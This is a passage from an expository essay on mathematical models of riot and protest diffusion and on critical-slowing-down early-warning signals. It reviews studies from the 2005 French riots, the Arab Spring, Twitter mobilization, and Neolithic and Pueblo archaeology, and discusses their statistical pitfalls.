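The model fit three départements only after the researchers gave each its own value of β, and they could not explain one of these exceptions. Argenteuil rioted earlier than the model predicted, perhaps because the interior minister had made a speech there on 25 October that residents found provocative. The model also assumes a single shock, but on 30 October tear gas from a police grenade filled a mosque in Clichy-sous-Bois and angered people far beyond the town. Distance is probably a proxy for friendships and family ties, which nobody measured. Still, equally deprived places rioted later if they were farther from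 Paris, and diffusion explains that more easily than a common cause alone.

### Events that raise the chance of more events

The epidemic model needs an estimate of how many people might riot. Another family of models needs only a list of dates. In a self-exciting model, each event raises the chance of another for a while, and then the effect fades. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), a review, traces the idea to the statistician Alan Hawkes in 1971. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The usual form is

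r(t) = μ + Σ a·e^(−b(t − tᵢ))

where r(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, μ is the rate of events that arise on their own, and the sum runs over all past events, at times tᵢ. Each event lifts the rate by a, and the lift fades at speed b. Dividing a by b gives the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. It plays the same part as the reproduction number. With a ratio of 0.8, a spontaneous event starts a chain of five events on average, counting itself, and with 0.95 a chain of twenty.

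*Temporal clustering of disorder events during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Campedelli, D'Orsogna and Topaz, 2021) fitted this model to pandemic-related protests, riots and other violence in the three countries with the most recorded events in 2020. The chain lengths in the last column follow from the paper's estimates.

| Country | Events | Spontaneous events per day | Branching ratio | How long an event's influence lasts | Events per chain |
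|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,910 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 11 hours | 18 |
| Israel | 3,531 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1 hour | 35 |
| Mexico | 1,276 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 10 hours | 5 |

In all three countries, the self-exciting model fitted better than one in which events happen independently at a constant rate. That does not show that protests caused one another, because a constant rate fits poorly whenever events cluster, and shared causes can also produce clusters. The start or end of a lockdown could set off many protests at once. In Israel, the Flag Movement called protests nationwide, and weekly counts in four regions rose and fell almost in unison, with correlations above 0.99. An influence that lasts an hour looks more like the result of a shared timetable than of people in Haifa learning from people in Tel Aviv. In India, the busiest day was 29 June, when the opposition Congress party organised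 protests against fuel prices. The branching ratio therefore measures clustering in time, whatever its cause.

Bahid, Kutsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The statistical and dynamic modeling of the first part of the 2013-2014...*, studied Ukraine's Euromaidan protests. The movement began in Kyiv on 21 November 2013, after President Viktor Yanukovych's government suspended plans to sign an agreement with the European Union. The researchers fitted self-exciting models to events in each region and found that activity in Kyiv drove activity elsewhere. Regions with similar politics influenced each other more, but distance had no discernible effect, although it had mattered a great deal in France. A plausible reason for the difference is that the French riots made no political demands and spread through neighbourhoods, whereas Euromaidan was about the country's political direction, and people in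 Lviv could identify with the crowd in Kyiv from 500 kilometres away.

This result is weaker than the French one. The data came from news reports, and the researchers left out nine regions where protests took place but the media recorded little activity. They judged each region's politics by its vote in the 2014 presidential election, which came after the protests and may partly reflect them. They also found that injuries and police repression tended to precede more protest. That fits the idea that a clumsy crackdown draws in more protesters, but police also use more force when they expect a movement to grow.

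### Stress that builds like fuel in a forest

Epidemic and self-exciting models describe a single wave well, but they are less able to explain why a country has decades of small protests and then an enormous one. *Global Civil Unrest* (Braha, 2012) explains this with a model that physicists first used for forest fires. It represents a country as a grid of towns. From time to time, a calm town becomes susceptible as economic and political stress builds up, like a tree growing on bare ground. Much more rarely, unrest breaks out spontaneously in a susceptible town. It then spreads quickly, with some probability at each step, to susceptible neighbours and along a few long-distance links. Stress has to build up again before those towns can have another outbreak.

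The same trigger can have very different results, depending on how many towns are susceptible to unrest. If susceptible towns are few and scattered, unrest dies out after one or two. Once there are enough of them, they form a connected cluster that stretches across the country. On a large square grid with no long-distance links, where unrest always passes between susceptible neighbours, this happens when about 59% of towns are susceptible. Long-distance links lower this threshold. Small outbreaks release only a little of the stress, so it can keep accumulating until a large outbreak releases it. Physicists call a system that drifts to its threshold in this way, without outside control, self-organized critical. Its outbreaks come in all sizes, and their size depends much more on the accumulated stress than on the trigger.

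Braha compared the model with yearly counts of demonstrations, riots and general strikes in 170 countries from 1919 to 2008. With just two numbers adjusted for each of 14 regions, the probability that unrest spreads and the frequency of long-distance links, the model reproduced how often years with few, many or very many events occurred. Braha concluded that outside causes are not necessary to explain these data, and that the search for variables that predict when and where unrest occurs "may be illusory".

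That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model reproduces how many years had a given number of events, but not which years they were, and many other processes would give a similar mix of frequent small years and rare large ones. For example, food prices, elections and police behaviour could produce that mix if they multiplied each other's effects. The model also has outside causes built in, since hunger or repression is what would make a town susceptible. The fit does show that the worst years need not have had exceptional causes.

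### Calm and turbulent phases

If stress builds up and is released suddenly, a country should alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Braha (2023) looked for such periods in 170 countries from 1946 to 2017, combining eight kinds of event, from demonstrations to revolutions, into a weighted score for each country and year. The main source was the *New York Times*.

The method, a hidden Markov model, assumes that each country is in a phase that nobody can observe directly. Each phase has its own probabilities of producing high or low scores, and each year the country either stays in its phase or switches. Braha compares the phase to climate and the year's events to weather, since one stormy year can occur in a calm phase. In Spain, for example, a turbulent phase has a 94% chance of continuing into the next year and a calm phase has an 87% chance, so turbulent phases last about 17 years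 on average and calm ones about 8. Braha chooses the number of phases for each country with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

The paper classifies 81 countries as having two phases, 5 as having three and 64 as having one. These add up to 150, so 20 countries are missing from the count. The paper calls the support for recurring phases compelling, but in 43% of the classified countries the yearly scores look like independent draws from a single distribution, with no sign of switching between phases.

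The main test of the model compares the overall distribution of simulated and real scores but ignores the order of the years, which is what would show switching between phases. The method also treats years with no recorded events as missing data, so some of the calmest years drop out. Braha says that a pattern of phases does not confirm self-organized criticality, because other mechanisms could produce it. A long war, or a dictatorship that later fell, would also give a country two phases.

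The phases are clearest in hindsight. The method places the surge in Egypt in late 2010 at the start of a turbulent phase and assigns the violence of 1954, 1986, 1992 and 1993 to a calm one. But it works out the most likely sequence of phases from the whole record, including what happened after 2010. Someone in Cairo in December 2010 would have seen only another bad year. In a popular essay, *The physics of predicting riots*, Braha describes unrest as "both predictable and cyclical" and imagines forecasting it like the weather. The paper used its model to look for phases and only suggested forecasting as a later use.

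### The Arab Spring

It is hard to separate diffusion from common causes in the uprisings of 2011, because both were plainly at work. Around the time Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January, people in Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania set themselves on fire, as Bouazizi had done. This is hard to explain except as imitation. Mass protests began in Egypt on 25 January, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. By late March there had been large uprisings in Yemen, Bahrain, Libya and Syria. Crowds in several countries copied the occupation of a central square and chanted the same slogan, "The people want the fall of the regime."

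The Arab Spring countries also shared high youth unemployment, ageing rulers and record food prices in the winter of 2010–11. But food prices had also spiked in 2008, and Egypt had strikes and riots that spring without a revolution. January 2011 differed because millions of people watched the news, in a language they shared, that an Arab crowd had driven out a president. In Kuran's terms, this would have changed what people expected of each other more than what they wanted. The uprisings also did not simply spread from neighbour to neighbour, since Egypt rose before Libya, which lies between Egypt and Tunisia.

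The spread failed in many places. Algeria had riots over food prices in January, but the government lowered the prices of sugar and cooking oil, and no broader movement took hold. In Saudi Arabia, activists called a "day of rage" for 11 March, but hardly anyone came out in Riyadh. The king had already announced tens of billions of dollars in new benefits. Bahrain's protests were very large for its size, but the government crushed them with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces.

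In Syria, a call for protests in Damascus in early February 2011 drew almost nobody. The uprising began in mid-March in Daraa, a southern provincial city, after police arrested boys for anti-government graffiti. In *Social Movement Theory and the Onset of the Popular Uprising in Syria*, Leenders argues that social networks there spread the sense of opportunity created by the Arab Spring, which helps explain why the uprising began in relatively peripheral areas. This fits the finding that risky behaviour spreads through people who know each other well. People across Syria could watch the Tahrir Square protests on television in February, but people in Daraa also had relatives and neighbours who were willing to protest with them.

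An epidemic model can describe these differences by giving Algeria a reproduction number below 1 and Egypt one above 1. But nobody measured either number beforehand, so the model only restates the outcome. Governments also changed the number during the protests, by spending money in Saudi Arabia and deploying troops in Bahrain.

### Who spreads protest online

Researchers could follow recruitment in these years more closely than before because so much of it happened on Twitter. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) studied Spain's protests of May 2011. They found that the users who set off cascades of messages tended to be central in the network, but the people who joined earliest had no typical position in it. These findings partly support the idea that well-connected users matter most, as they would in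 spreading a disease.

*The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (Barberá, Wang and colleagues, 2015) analyzes 30 million messages about the 2013 protests that began in Istanbul's Gezi Park. The researchers divided the network of retweets into layers by repeatedly removing the users with the fewest connections. Most retweeted messages came from the innermost layers, which also had the highest share of users who had posted from the park. But removing the five outermost layers cut the number of followers whom protest messages could reach by slightly more than half, because there were very many peripheral users, though each did little.

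Two studies of the Arab Spring come closer to measuring whether online messages bring people into the street, rather than just reach them. *Online social networks and offline protest* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Mocanu and colleagues, 2015) matched almost 14 million geolocated tweets to protests in 16 countries. When more messages converged on the same hashtags, there was more protest the next day. *Spontaneous Collective Action* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2017), which tracked daily protests in 16 countries over 14 months, found that users at the core of the network had no effect on the level of protest and that peripheral users did the mobilizing.

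This fits Lohmann's argument that protest by ordinary people is more persuasive evidence of discontent than protest by known dissidents. The Egyptian government, by contrast, thought that only the Muslim Brotherhood could have raised such crowds, and jailed many of its leaders, although they had not sanctioned the protests.

The tweets did not necessarily cause the protests. People also post a hashtag because they already know a march is planned, and few Egyptians or Syrians used Twitter in 2011. Influence can run in both directions. *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest* (2025) cites research on the Occupy movement against inequality in which online activity and street protest each helped to predict the other. The Arab Spring studies do cast doubt on the idea that a few influential accounts ran the uprisings.

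### What the models can forecast

These models are most useful after unrest has begun. In preliminary results from Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues, the model predicted the course of the riots in the rest of France quite accurately once activity had peaked around Paris. Such a forecast could have helped police in cities like Lyon, though by then the riots had been going for about a week. A self-exciting model can similarly estimate how many further events today's are likely to trigger. The forest-fire model works over a longer period, using the frequency of small and medium outbreaks to estimate how often very large ones will occur.

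None of these models predicts the date of the first outbreak, because each takes it as given. The French model starts on 27 October in Clichy-sous-Bois because the researchers set that as its starting point. In the self-exciting model, spontaneous events arrive at random, as do the sparks in the forest-fire model. Whether forecasting systems that use prices, elections and past conflict can do better is a separate question.

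Knowing how close a country is to the threshold would help even without a predicted date, but the models mostly estimate this from the unrest itself. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues noticed that their condition for a riot "seems too easy to satisfy", since with the fitted parameters any disturbance at any time would have started one. They suggest that tension had raised people's susceptibility in the weeks or months before the deaths. If so, it would have been useful to measure that rise in the summer of 2005, but there were no riots then to fit a model to.

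## Critical slowing down and how it is measured

Riot models need data from a riot, but critical slowing down can appear earlier, as a system takes longer to recover from small, everyday disturbances. If a government's approval used to recover from a scandal in a month and now takes half a year, the government may be nearing a threshold, even if its average approval has not changed.

### Why recovery slows

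The simplest equation in which a stable state vanishes is

dx/dt = μ − x²

where μ is the remaining distance to the threshold. The equation for hardship and upheaval in the first section turns into this one near the point where the quiet state disappears, apart from changes of scale and sign. Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, use it to explain the slowing.

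The value of x stops changing where x² = μ, at the two resting points √μ and −√μ. If x is slightly above √μ, x² is larger than μ and x falls back, and if x is slightly below, it rises. So √μ is the stable state, and a similar check shows that −√μ is the rim. The two merge when μ reaches 0.

To find the speed of recovery, let y be a small displacement from the stable state, so that x = √μ + y. Then

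dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ·y − y²

When y is small, y² is negligible, so the displacement shrinks at the rate λ = 2√μ, and after time t a fraction e^(−λt) of it remains. With μ = 1, the displacement halves in 0.35 units of time. With μ = 0.01, this takes 3.5 units, and at the threshold, where λ is 0, the displacement does not shrink at all in this approximation.

The rim lies 2√μ from the stable state, so in this model resilience equals the recovery rate, and the two shrink together. This makes slow recovery a useful sign of low resilience, since measuring resilience directly would mean pushing a society until it tipped.

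The warning comes late, however, because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of μ. If μ falls steadily, the recovery rate has dropped by only 29% when μ is halfway to the threshold, and the remaining 71% is lost in the second half.

A disturbance loses a fraction 1 − g of its size on each trip round the feedback loop, where g is the loop gain. As g approaches 1, that fraction falls to 0 and recovery slows.

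### Two signals in a noisy record

Nobody can give a country a standard push and time its recovery, but small shocks hit it constantly. Near the stable state, their effect is roughly

dy = −λy dt + σ dW

where dW is a random shock, independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Two measurable quantities follow from this equation.

One measure is the variance V, which describes how widely the readings scatter. In a short time dt, recovery shrinks every displacement by a fraction λ dt, which reduces the variance by 2λV dt, while the shocks add σ² dt. The variance settles where the two balance, so V = σ²/(2λ).

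The other indicator is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it. After an interval Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the current displacement remains, and the rest of the next reading comes from new, independent shocks. The correlation between the two readings is therefore e^(−λΔt). As λ falls to 0, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

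Suppose that a society's recovery rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 a month, and that someone records its state once a month:

| Recovery rate λ | Months to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the start | Distance to threshold left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 3 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 6 | 3% |

This is harder to detect than it looks from the first and last rows. An autocorrelation of 0.55 estimated from 60 monthly readings has a standard error of about 0.11. By the time λ has fallen to 0.4, the system has covered more than half the distance to the threshold, but the autocorrelation has risen by only 0.12, about one standard error.

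Variance can also rise while autocorrelation stays the same. If the shocks grow to about 2.4 times their former size while the recovery rate stays at 0.6, the variance rises sixfold and the autocorrelation remains at 0.55. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of critical slowing down than a rise in variance alone.

Large shocks can also knock a system briefly into its other state and back, which researchers call flickering. According to *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012), flickering raises the variance too, skews the distribution of the readings and makes extreme values more common.

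### From a record to a warning

An analyst first chooses a variable and how often to record it. The variable has to be one that recovers more slowly as the system loses stability. Chekroun and Lucarini show that a system can be losing stability while the measured quantity gives no sign of it. The interval between readings must also be short compared with the recovery time. In the example above, yearly readings would have an autocorrelation of practically 0 at the start and 0.30 at the end.

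The next step is detrending, which means subtracting the slow drift so that only the fluctuations around it remain. This is commonly done by smoothing the series and subtracting the smoothed curve. Any drift left over raises the autocorrelation and can be mistaken for memory. Suppose monthly readings consist of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a steady rise of 0.05 a month. Within a 60-month stretch their autocorrelation is about 0.4, although the fluctuations have no memory. If the smoothed curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it lowers the autocorrelation, because it also removes the slow swings that critical slowing down produces.

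The analyst then computes the variance and autocorrelation inside a window, often half as long as the record, moves the window one step along and repeats the calculation. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends at least 30 to 50 readings per window. A shorter window gives erratic estimates, and one that is too long blurs the change the analyst is looking for.

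Kendall's τ measures how steadily the resulting values rise. Among all pairs of values, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. For the values 0.55, 0.60, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.90, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. A τ of 1 means the values always rise, and a τ near 0 means they have no overall trend.

A high τ can arise by chance, so the final step compares it with the τ of artificial series that are not approaching a threshold. These series should keep the autocorrelation the real system has in normal times, which shuffling the readings would destroy. A common method breaks the detrended series into waves of different lengths, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them together again, which preserves the autocorrelation. If 40 of 1,000 such series have a τ at least as high as the real one, a trend that strong would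 turn up about 4% of the time in a system that was not changing.

Kuehn and colleagues carried out most of these steps on 477 million Twitter messages from the second half of 2009. They computed the hourly share of messages tagged for Halloween, Thanksgiving or Christmas, removed the linear trend within 50-hour windows moved 5 hours at a time, and found that variance and autocorrelation rose before each holiday. They present this as a proof of principle that the signals can appear in social data, but it may show less than that. The calendar sets the date of Halloween, and the variance of a count normally grows with the count, so the variance could rise without any loss of stability.

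### Choices that manufacture a trend

Overlapping windows make trends look stronger than they are. With a 60-month window, 120 monthly readings give 61 values of each indicator, but neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 readings, and only the first and last windows share none. One unusual year can therefore push the indicator up for dozens of steps and produce a high τ. Standard significance tests assume independent values, so they will give this trend a misleadingly small p-value.

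*Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) warns that τ also depends on the window size, the sampling rate and the length of the series. In a sensitivity test in *Probabilistic multivariate early warning signals* (2022), the methods were correct for only a small set of smoothing and window settings. An analyst who tries many settings and reports only those that produce a warning can find one in almost any record.

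Trying many indicators has the same effect. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list fifteen of them. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The real figure is lower because the indicators overlap, but still well above 5%.

The data may also change for reasons unrelated to stability. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that replacing a measuring instrument can shift both variance and autocorrelation. The same could happen when a protest database begins to include local newspapers. If better coverage raises the recorded number of protests from 10 to 40 a month, the variance of the monthly count may quadruple too.

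No cut-off for τ reliably separates an approaching threshold from growing noise. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) computed τ for seven simulated cases approaching a threshold and for a control with only steadily growing noise. The seven cases averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, while the control averaged 0.87.

### How well newer methods perform

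A warning method can miss a transition or raise a false alarm, and a stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more transitions. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) proposed judging warning signals with the ROC curve, which plots the share of transitions caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen system that tips gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

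A forecast must also say when a system will tip. Otherwise nobody can test it, as Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. One way to estimate the date is to extend the trend in the recovery rate, λ. Because λ² = 4μ, λ² falls in a straight line if the system approaches the threshold steadily, and the analyst can extend that line to 0, where the threshold lies. If the recovery rate in the table took five years to fall from 0.6 to 0.1, the threshold would by then be less than two months away. When the rate was 0.3, the threshold would have been about 15 months away.

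Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, tested this approach on simulated systems in which the outside pressure either rose past the threshold or stopped short of it. It worked well when the threshold was close and the deadline short, but its skill fell quickly for longer deadlines and earlier forecasts, even in this idealized case. In another simulation, the pressure approached the threshold and then eased, and the method forecast a transition that never came. This is a serious weakness for forecasting in societies, because governments respond to trouble, and a trend they are trying to reverse may not continue in a straight line.

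Ashwin and colleagues also studied a slow system that drives a faster one, as a failing economy might weaken a government's hold on power. The faster system can tip while the slow one is still partway through its own transition. Warnings for the faster system then exist only during that transition, even if the original pressure built for years.

Masuda's method uses the variance alone. Near a threshold the variance should rise ever more steeply, so the method repeatedly fits both a straight line and a steepening curve to the data. It raises an alarm when the curve has fit clearly better three times in a row, and it forecasts the threshold as the point where the curve goes to infinity. In 100 runs of each of the seven cases, it detected the approach in 93% to 100% of runs, and it raised no false alarms in 200 control runs. Its forecasts of the threshold's location were much less accurate.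 Depending on the case, between 21% and 91% of them fell within a tenth of the range covered, and forecasts made at early alarms tended to place the threshold too near.

These results came from 100 readings at each of up to 50 levels of outside pressure, far more than most social records contain. Masuda did not test the method on real data because there is little experimental evidence that variance near real tipping points follows the steepening curve.

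Researchers also train neural networks on many simulated systems to recognize the patterns that distinguish those that tip from those that don't. Du Plessis and colleagues report that such networks can detect more transitions, raise fewer false alarms and give earlier warning than the standard indicators. The networks are still prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training data, and no one has a large collection of well-recorded societies to train them on.

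Spatial signals come from measuring many places at one time instead of following one place for years. For example, an analyst might measure a hundred districts in the same week and look at how widely they differ. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected variance across places is the sum of a part from lasting differences between them and a part from their fluctuations. Only the second part grows without limit near a threshold. Suppose the lasting differences between rich and poor districts contribute 4 and the fluctuations 0.1. If the fluctuations' contribution grows sixfold, the total rises only from 4.1 to 4.6, and a slight narrowing of the gap between rich and poor would cancel even that increase. Subtracting each district's own normal level reduces this problem.

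In Masuda's simulations on five networks, including the American power grid and a network of jazz musicians, five common spatial indicators gave conflicting results. The same indicator on the same network could rise under one kind of pressure and fall under another. A rise in spatial variance therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the network and what is driving the change.

### When the signal is missing or false

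Du Plessis and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the standard method. The transition must come from a slow approach to a bifurcation, with small and simple noise. The data must be good and frequent enough, and the system must be fairly close to the threshold, with pressure that keeps moving in the same direction. Each assumption can fail, and Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude from such cases that slowing does not precede every sudden shift and can also occur when no shift follows.

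Noise-induced tipping can become more likely without any slowing down. The average time before a shock tips the system grows exponentially with the height of the rim divided by the noise variance σ². If that exponent is 10 and σ² doubles, the exponent falls to 5 and escapes become about 150 times as frequent. The system recovers as fast as before, so its autocorrelation does not change, while its variance only doubles. The higher variance reflects a greater danger of tipping, but it does not mean that the society has become less stable. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, estimate the strength of the shocks separately from the pull back to the stable state, which can help to distinguish stronger shocks from a loss of stability. Their estimates become very uncertain near the transition, when they are most needed.

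Fast change causes just as much trouble for the standard indicators, variance and autocorrelation. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) simulated systems in which conditions changed quickly enough to cause tipping in some runs and slightly too slowly in others. Both indicators rose in both groups. The paper's own indicator is the error that a simple model of the system and the outside pressure on it makes when predicting the next step. This error rises when the system falls behind its moving basin. It separated the two groups better than the standard indicators, but it requires data on both the system and the pressure.

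Slowing can also precede a smooth change that involves no tipping point. In the conformity model m = tanh(Km + H) from earlier, if attitudes adjust gradually, the recovery rate is 1 minus the loop gain, or 1 − K(1 − m²). At K = 0.9, peer pressure is too weak to create a threshold, but the recovery rate still falls from 0.77 to 0.10 as dissent climbs from 7% to 50%, which would look like a standard warning of a jump. No jump follows, and the rate is back at 0.77 when dissent reaches 93%.

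In *Early warning of critical transitions*, Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether a transition will be abrupt or gentle. Near the stable state, a displacement u changes at a rate of roughly μu + su³, where μ is negative before the threshold and rises to 0 there. If s is negative, the new state grows smoothly out of the old one, and if s is positive, the system jumps. They estimated s from fluctuations before the transition and compared 100 simulated records of each type of transition at many distances from the threshold.

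With the longest records, which were about 50,000 times as long as the system's recovery time, the two types became almost perfectly separable well before the threshold. For a society that recovers at a rate of 0.6 per month, that would be roughly 7,000 years of data. Shorter records worked only near the point where chance shocks were likely to tip the system anyway, and with the shortest the method did no better than guessing. Recording many places at once reduced the time needed.

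Some systems speed up instead of slowing down. If the basin narrows and its sides steepen, small disturbances die out faster and both variance and autocorrelation fall, even though a smaller shock is enough to tip the system. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore advise testing for a trend in either direction, unless a model of the system predicts which way the indicators should move. A repressive government that crushed small protests ever faster while losing its ability to survive a large one might show this pattern.

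Persistent shocks can raise autocorrelation just as critical slowing down does. Suppose the recovery rate stays at 0.6 a month, but shocks that were once independent begin to persist, decaying at a rate of 0.5 a month. This might happen if news scandals ran for weeks instead of a day. Monthly autocorrelation then rises from 0.55 to 0.90, as it would if the shocks stayed independent and the recovery rate fell to 0.1. Du Plessis and colleagues describe corrected estimates that also model the persistence of the shocks, but these require even more data.

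Chekroun and Lucarini give the most extreme example of a false alarm. In a simulated system of two linked variables, they gradually increased how much a disturbance grows before it fades, but kept the underlying recovery rates fixed. The variance rose a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997. These are stronger warning signs than a real approach to a threshold produces, yet the system was no closer to tipping. They propose an index that compares the actual recovery rate with the rate implied by the variance. A value above 1 indicates this kind of amplification.

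### The prosecutor's fallacy

Much of the evidence for early warning signals comes from historical transitions, such as sudden climate shifts, that researchers found were preceded by rising variance or autocorrelation. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this reasoning to a criminal trial that confused the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. A prosecution expert had calculated that a randomly chosen person had a chance of less than 1 in 12 million of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a defendant who matched. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, and the California Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968.

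Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it becomes too small. Births and deaths happened at random, but the conditions never changed, so nothing was moving the population toward a threshold. Over a long period, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings then examined the data from before each collapse, as someone studying past collapses would. Many of these populations showed rising variance and autocorrelation, with much higher values of τ than identical populations that survived.

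A stable population can cross the threshold into collapse only if a run of bad luck carries it there before it recovers. During such a run, each reading is close to the last and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. At the moment of the warning, even the populations that went on to collapse were still more likely to recover. Someone who acted on every such warning would therefore mostly be responding to populations that were about to recover.

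Boettiger and Hastings found that a more specific test avoided the error in their simulations. They fitted a model of a system drifting toward a bifurcation and estimated the speed of the drift. The estimate did not differ from 0 in any of the 266 collapses. They caution that this approach may not always avoid the error. Experiments with many copies of the same system remove the problem, because the researchers also see the copies that survive. The best evidence that the signals can work therefore comes from experiments, such as those on laboratory populations of tiny aquatic animals whose numbers became more variable before they died out.

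The same error affects anyone who uses a signal. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses and in 20% of systems that remain stable, and that 20 of 1,000 systems will collapse. The signal will appear in 16 of those 20 and in 196 of the other 980, so only about 8% of the warnings will be right. A study of only the 20 collapses would report a success rate of 80%.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) shows what a full test involves, using the collapse of honeybee colonies. The researchers asked whether colonies can undergo critical transitions at all, whether a model of the transition produces slowing, whether the slowing would be visible with realistic measurements and noise, and whether it separates the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. They concluded that it gives no warning that a beekeeper could act on.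 Such a test is harder to run on societies, because beekeepers can compare many hives that died with many that lived, whereas most countries have collapsed rarely or never.

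## Whether societies slow down before they change

Researchers looking for critical slowing down in societies have often turned to archaeology, where the records are long and contain many completed changes. But nobody wrote down what people thought, so researchers have to infer the state of a society from remains such as charcoal, roof beams and house foundations.

### Farmers in Neolithic Europe

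Between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, populations in many parts of Europe grew quickly after farming arrived and then collapsed. *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) examines whether these populations had begun to recover more slowly from setbacks before they collapsed.

Sean Downey and Randall Haas's team estimated population from radiocarbon dates. Each date is a range of probable years for a piece of charcoal, bone or seed. Adding up the ranges for all the finds in a region gives a curve that should rise when more people were leaving things behind. In seven of nine regions, the curve's autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse. In the University of Maryland's *New Research by Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*, Downey says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had found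 such signals in human populations before, mainly because the method needs so much data.

The curve seems to follow large booms and busts. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that such curves agree with the ages of people buried in cemeteries, since a growing population has many children and buries more of them. But critical slowing down concerns the small fluctuations around the booms, which are harder to trust. A single date can cover a century or more, so neighbouring points on the curve share many of the same finds and resemble each other whatever the population did. Downey and his co-authors simulated this problem, along with uneven sampling and the gradual loss of older material, and concluded that such errors were unlikely to explain the rising trends.

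According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, most regions had a population boom after the first farmers arrived and a decline within a few hundred years. Even without statistics, a prediction that a boom would end within a few centuries would usually have been right. Few regions boomed and then held steady, so there is little to compare the collapses with. That makes it hard to say how often the warning signals would have been false alarms, and not knowing that rate leads to the prosecutor's fallacy.

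### Trees felled by Pueblo farmers

The Pueblo farmers of what is now the southwestern United States left a much more precise record. They built with timber, and a beam that still has its outermost ring shows the exact year the tree was felled. Scheffer and colleagues used yearly counts of felled trees from about AD 500 to 1300. Building grew and then dwindled several times, and these collapses closely match the ends of cultural periods that archaeologists had identified by 1927 from changes in pottery, architecture and settlement layout.

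The researchers studied five such transformations. They removed the slow trend in each period, usually by smoothing over 30 years, and computed autocorrelation and variance in a 60-year moving window. Both rose before four of the five transformations. They tested the trend in autocorrelation in each period against 1,000 randomized series, then combined the results into a single p-value of 0.0038.

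That number describes the five trends together. Five trends that each had a 10% probability of arising by chance would combine, by the same method, to a probability of about 1%. The combined result is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but it does not mean that every period shows a convincing trend. The five periods also share eight centuries of data, so they average about 160 years each, which is too short for three separate 60-year windows. Scheffer and colleagues chose the dates of the collapses by eye, but they left the collapses themselves out of the calculation, and the trends persisted under many other choices of smoothing and window.

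Autocorrelation was sometimes negative early in a period because years of heavy and light felling alternated. This does not fit the theory, in which autocorrelation equals e^(−λΔt) and cannot be negative. Part of the later rise may therefore be the fading of this two-year rhythm, but the trends remained when the researchers averaged neighbouring years to remove it.

### Can felled trees stand for attitudes?

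The Pueblo study is based on the conformity model, which describes attitudes toward the established order. Scheffer and colleagues concede that tree felling is not a straightforward measure of those attitudes. But they argue that fear, unrest and doubts about the future would all affect whether people kept building as usual, so some of the fluctuation in attitudes should show up in felling.

But a large village takes several years to build. If projects became fewer and bigger as settlements grew, one year's tree felling would resemble the last and the yearly totals would vary more, even if support for the established order had not weakened.

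A growing number of dated trees could also raise both indicators, variance and autocorrelation. If felling always swings about 30% around its trend with an autocorrelation of 0.5, and archaeologists recover a random sample of the beams, the measured autocorrelation is about 0.24 with 10 dated trees a year. It is lower than 0.5 because random variation in which beams survive hides much of the pattern. With 40 trees a year, it is about 0.39 and the variance is almost ten times as large, even though the society's recovery has not changed. This effect becomes small once the counts reach the hundreds, but the randomized series do not control for it, because they have no steady growth built in.

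Scheffer and colleagues thought it unlikely that people had simply become more set in their habits, because the variance rose too and because, in most periods, felling followed the conditions for growing maize more closely over time, though only one of those correlations was statistically significant.

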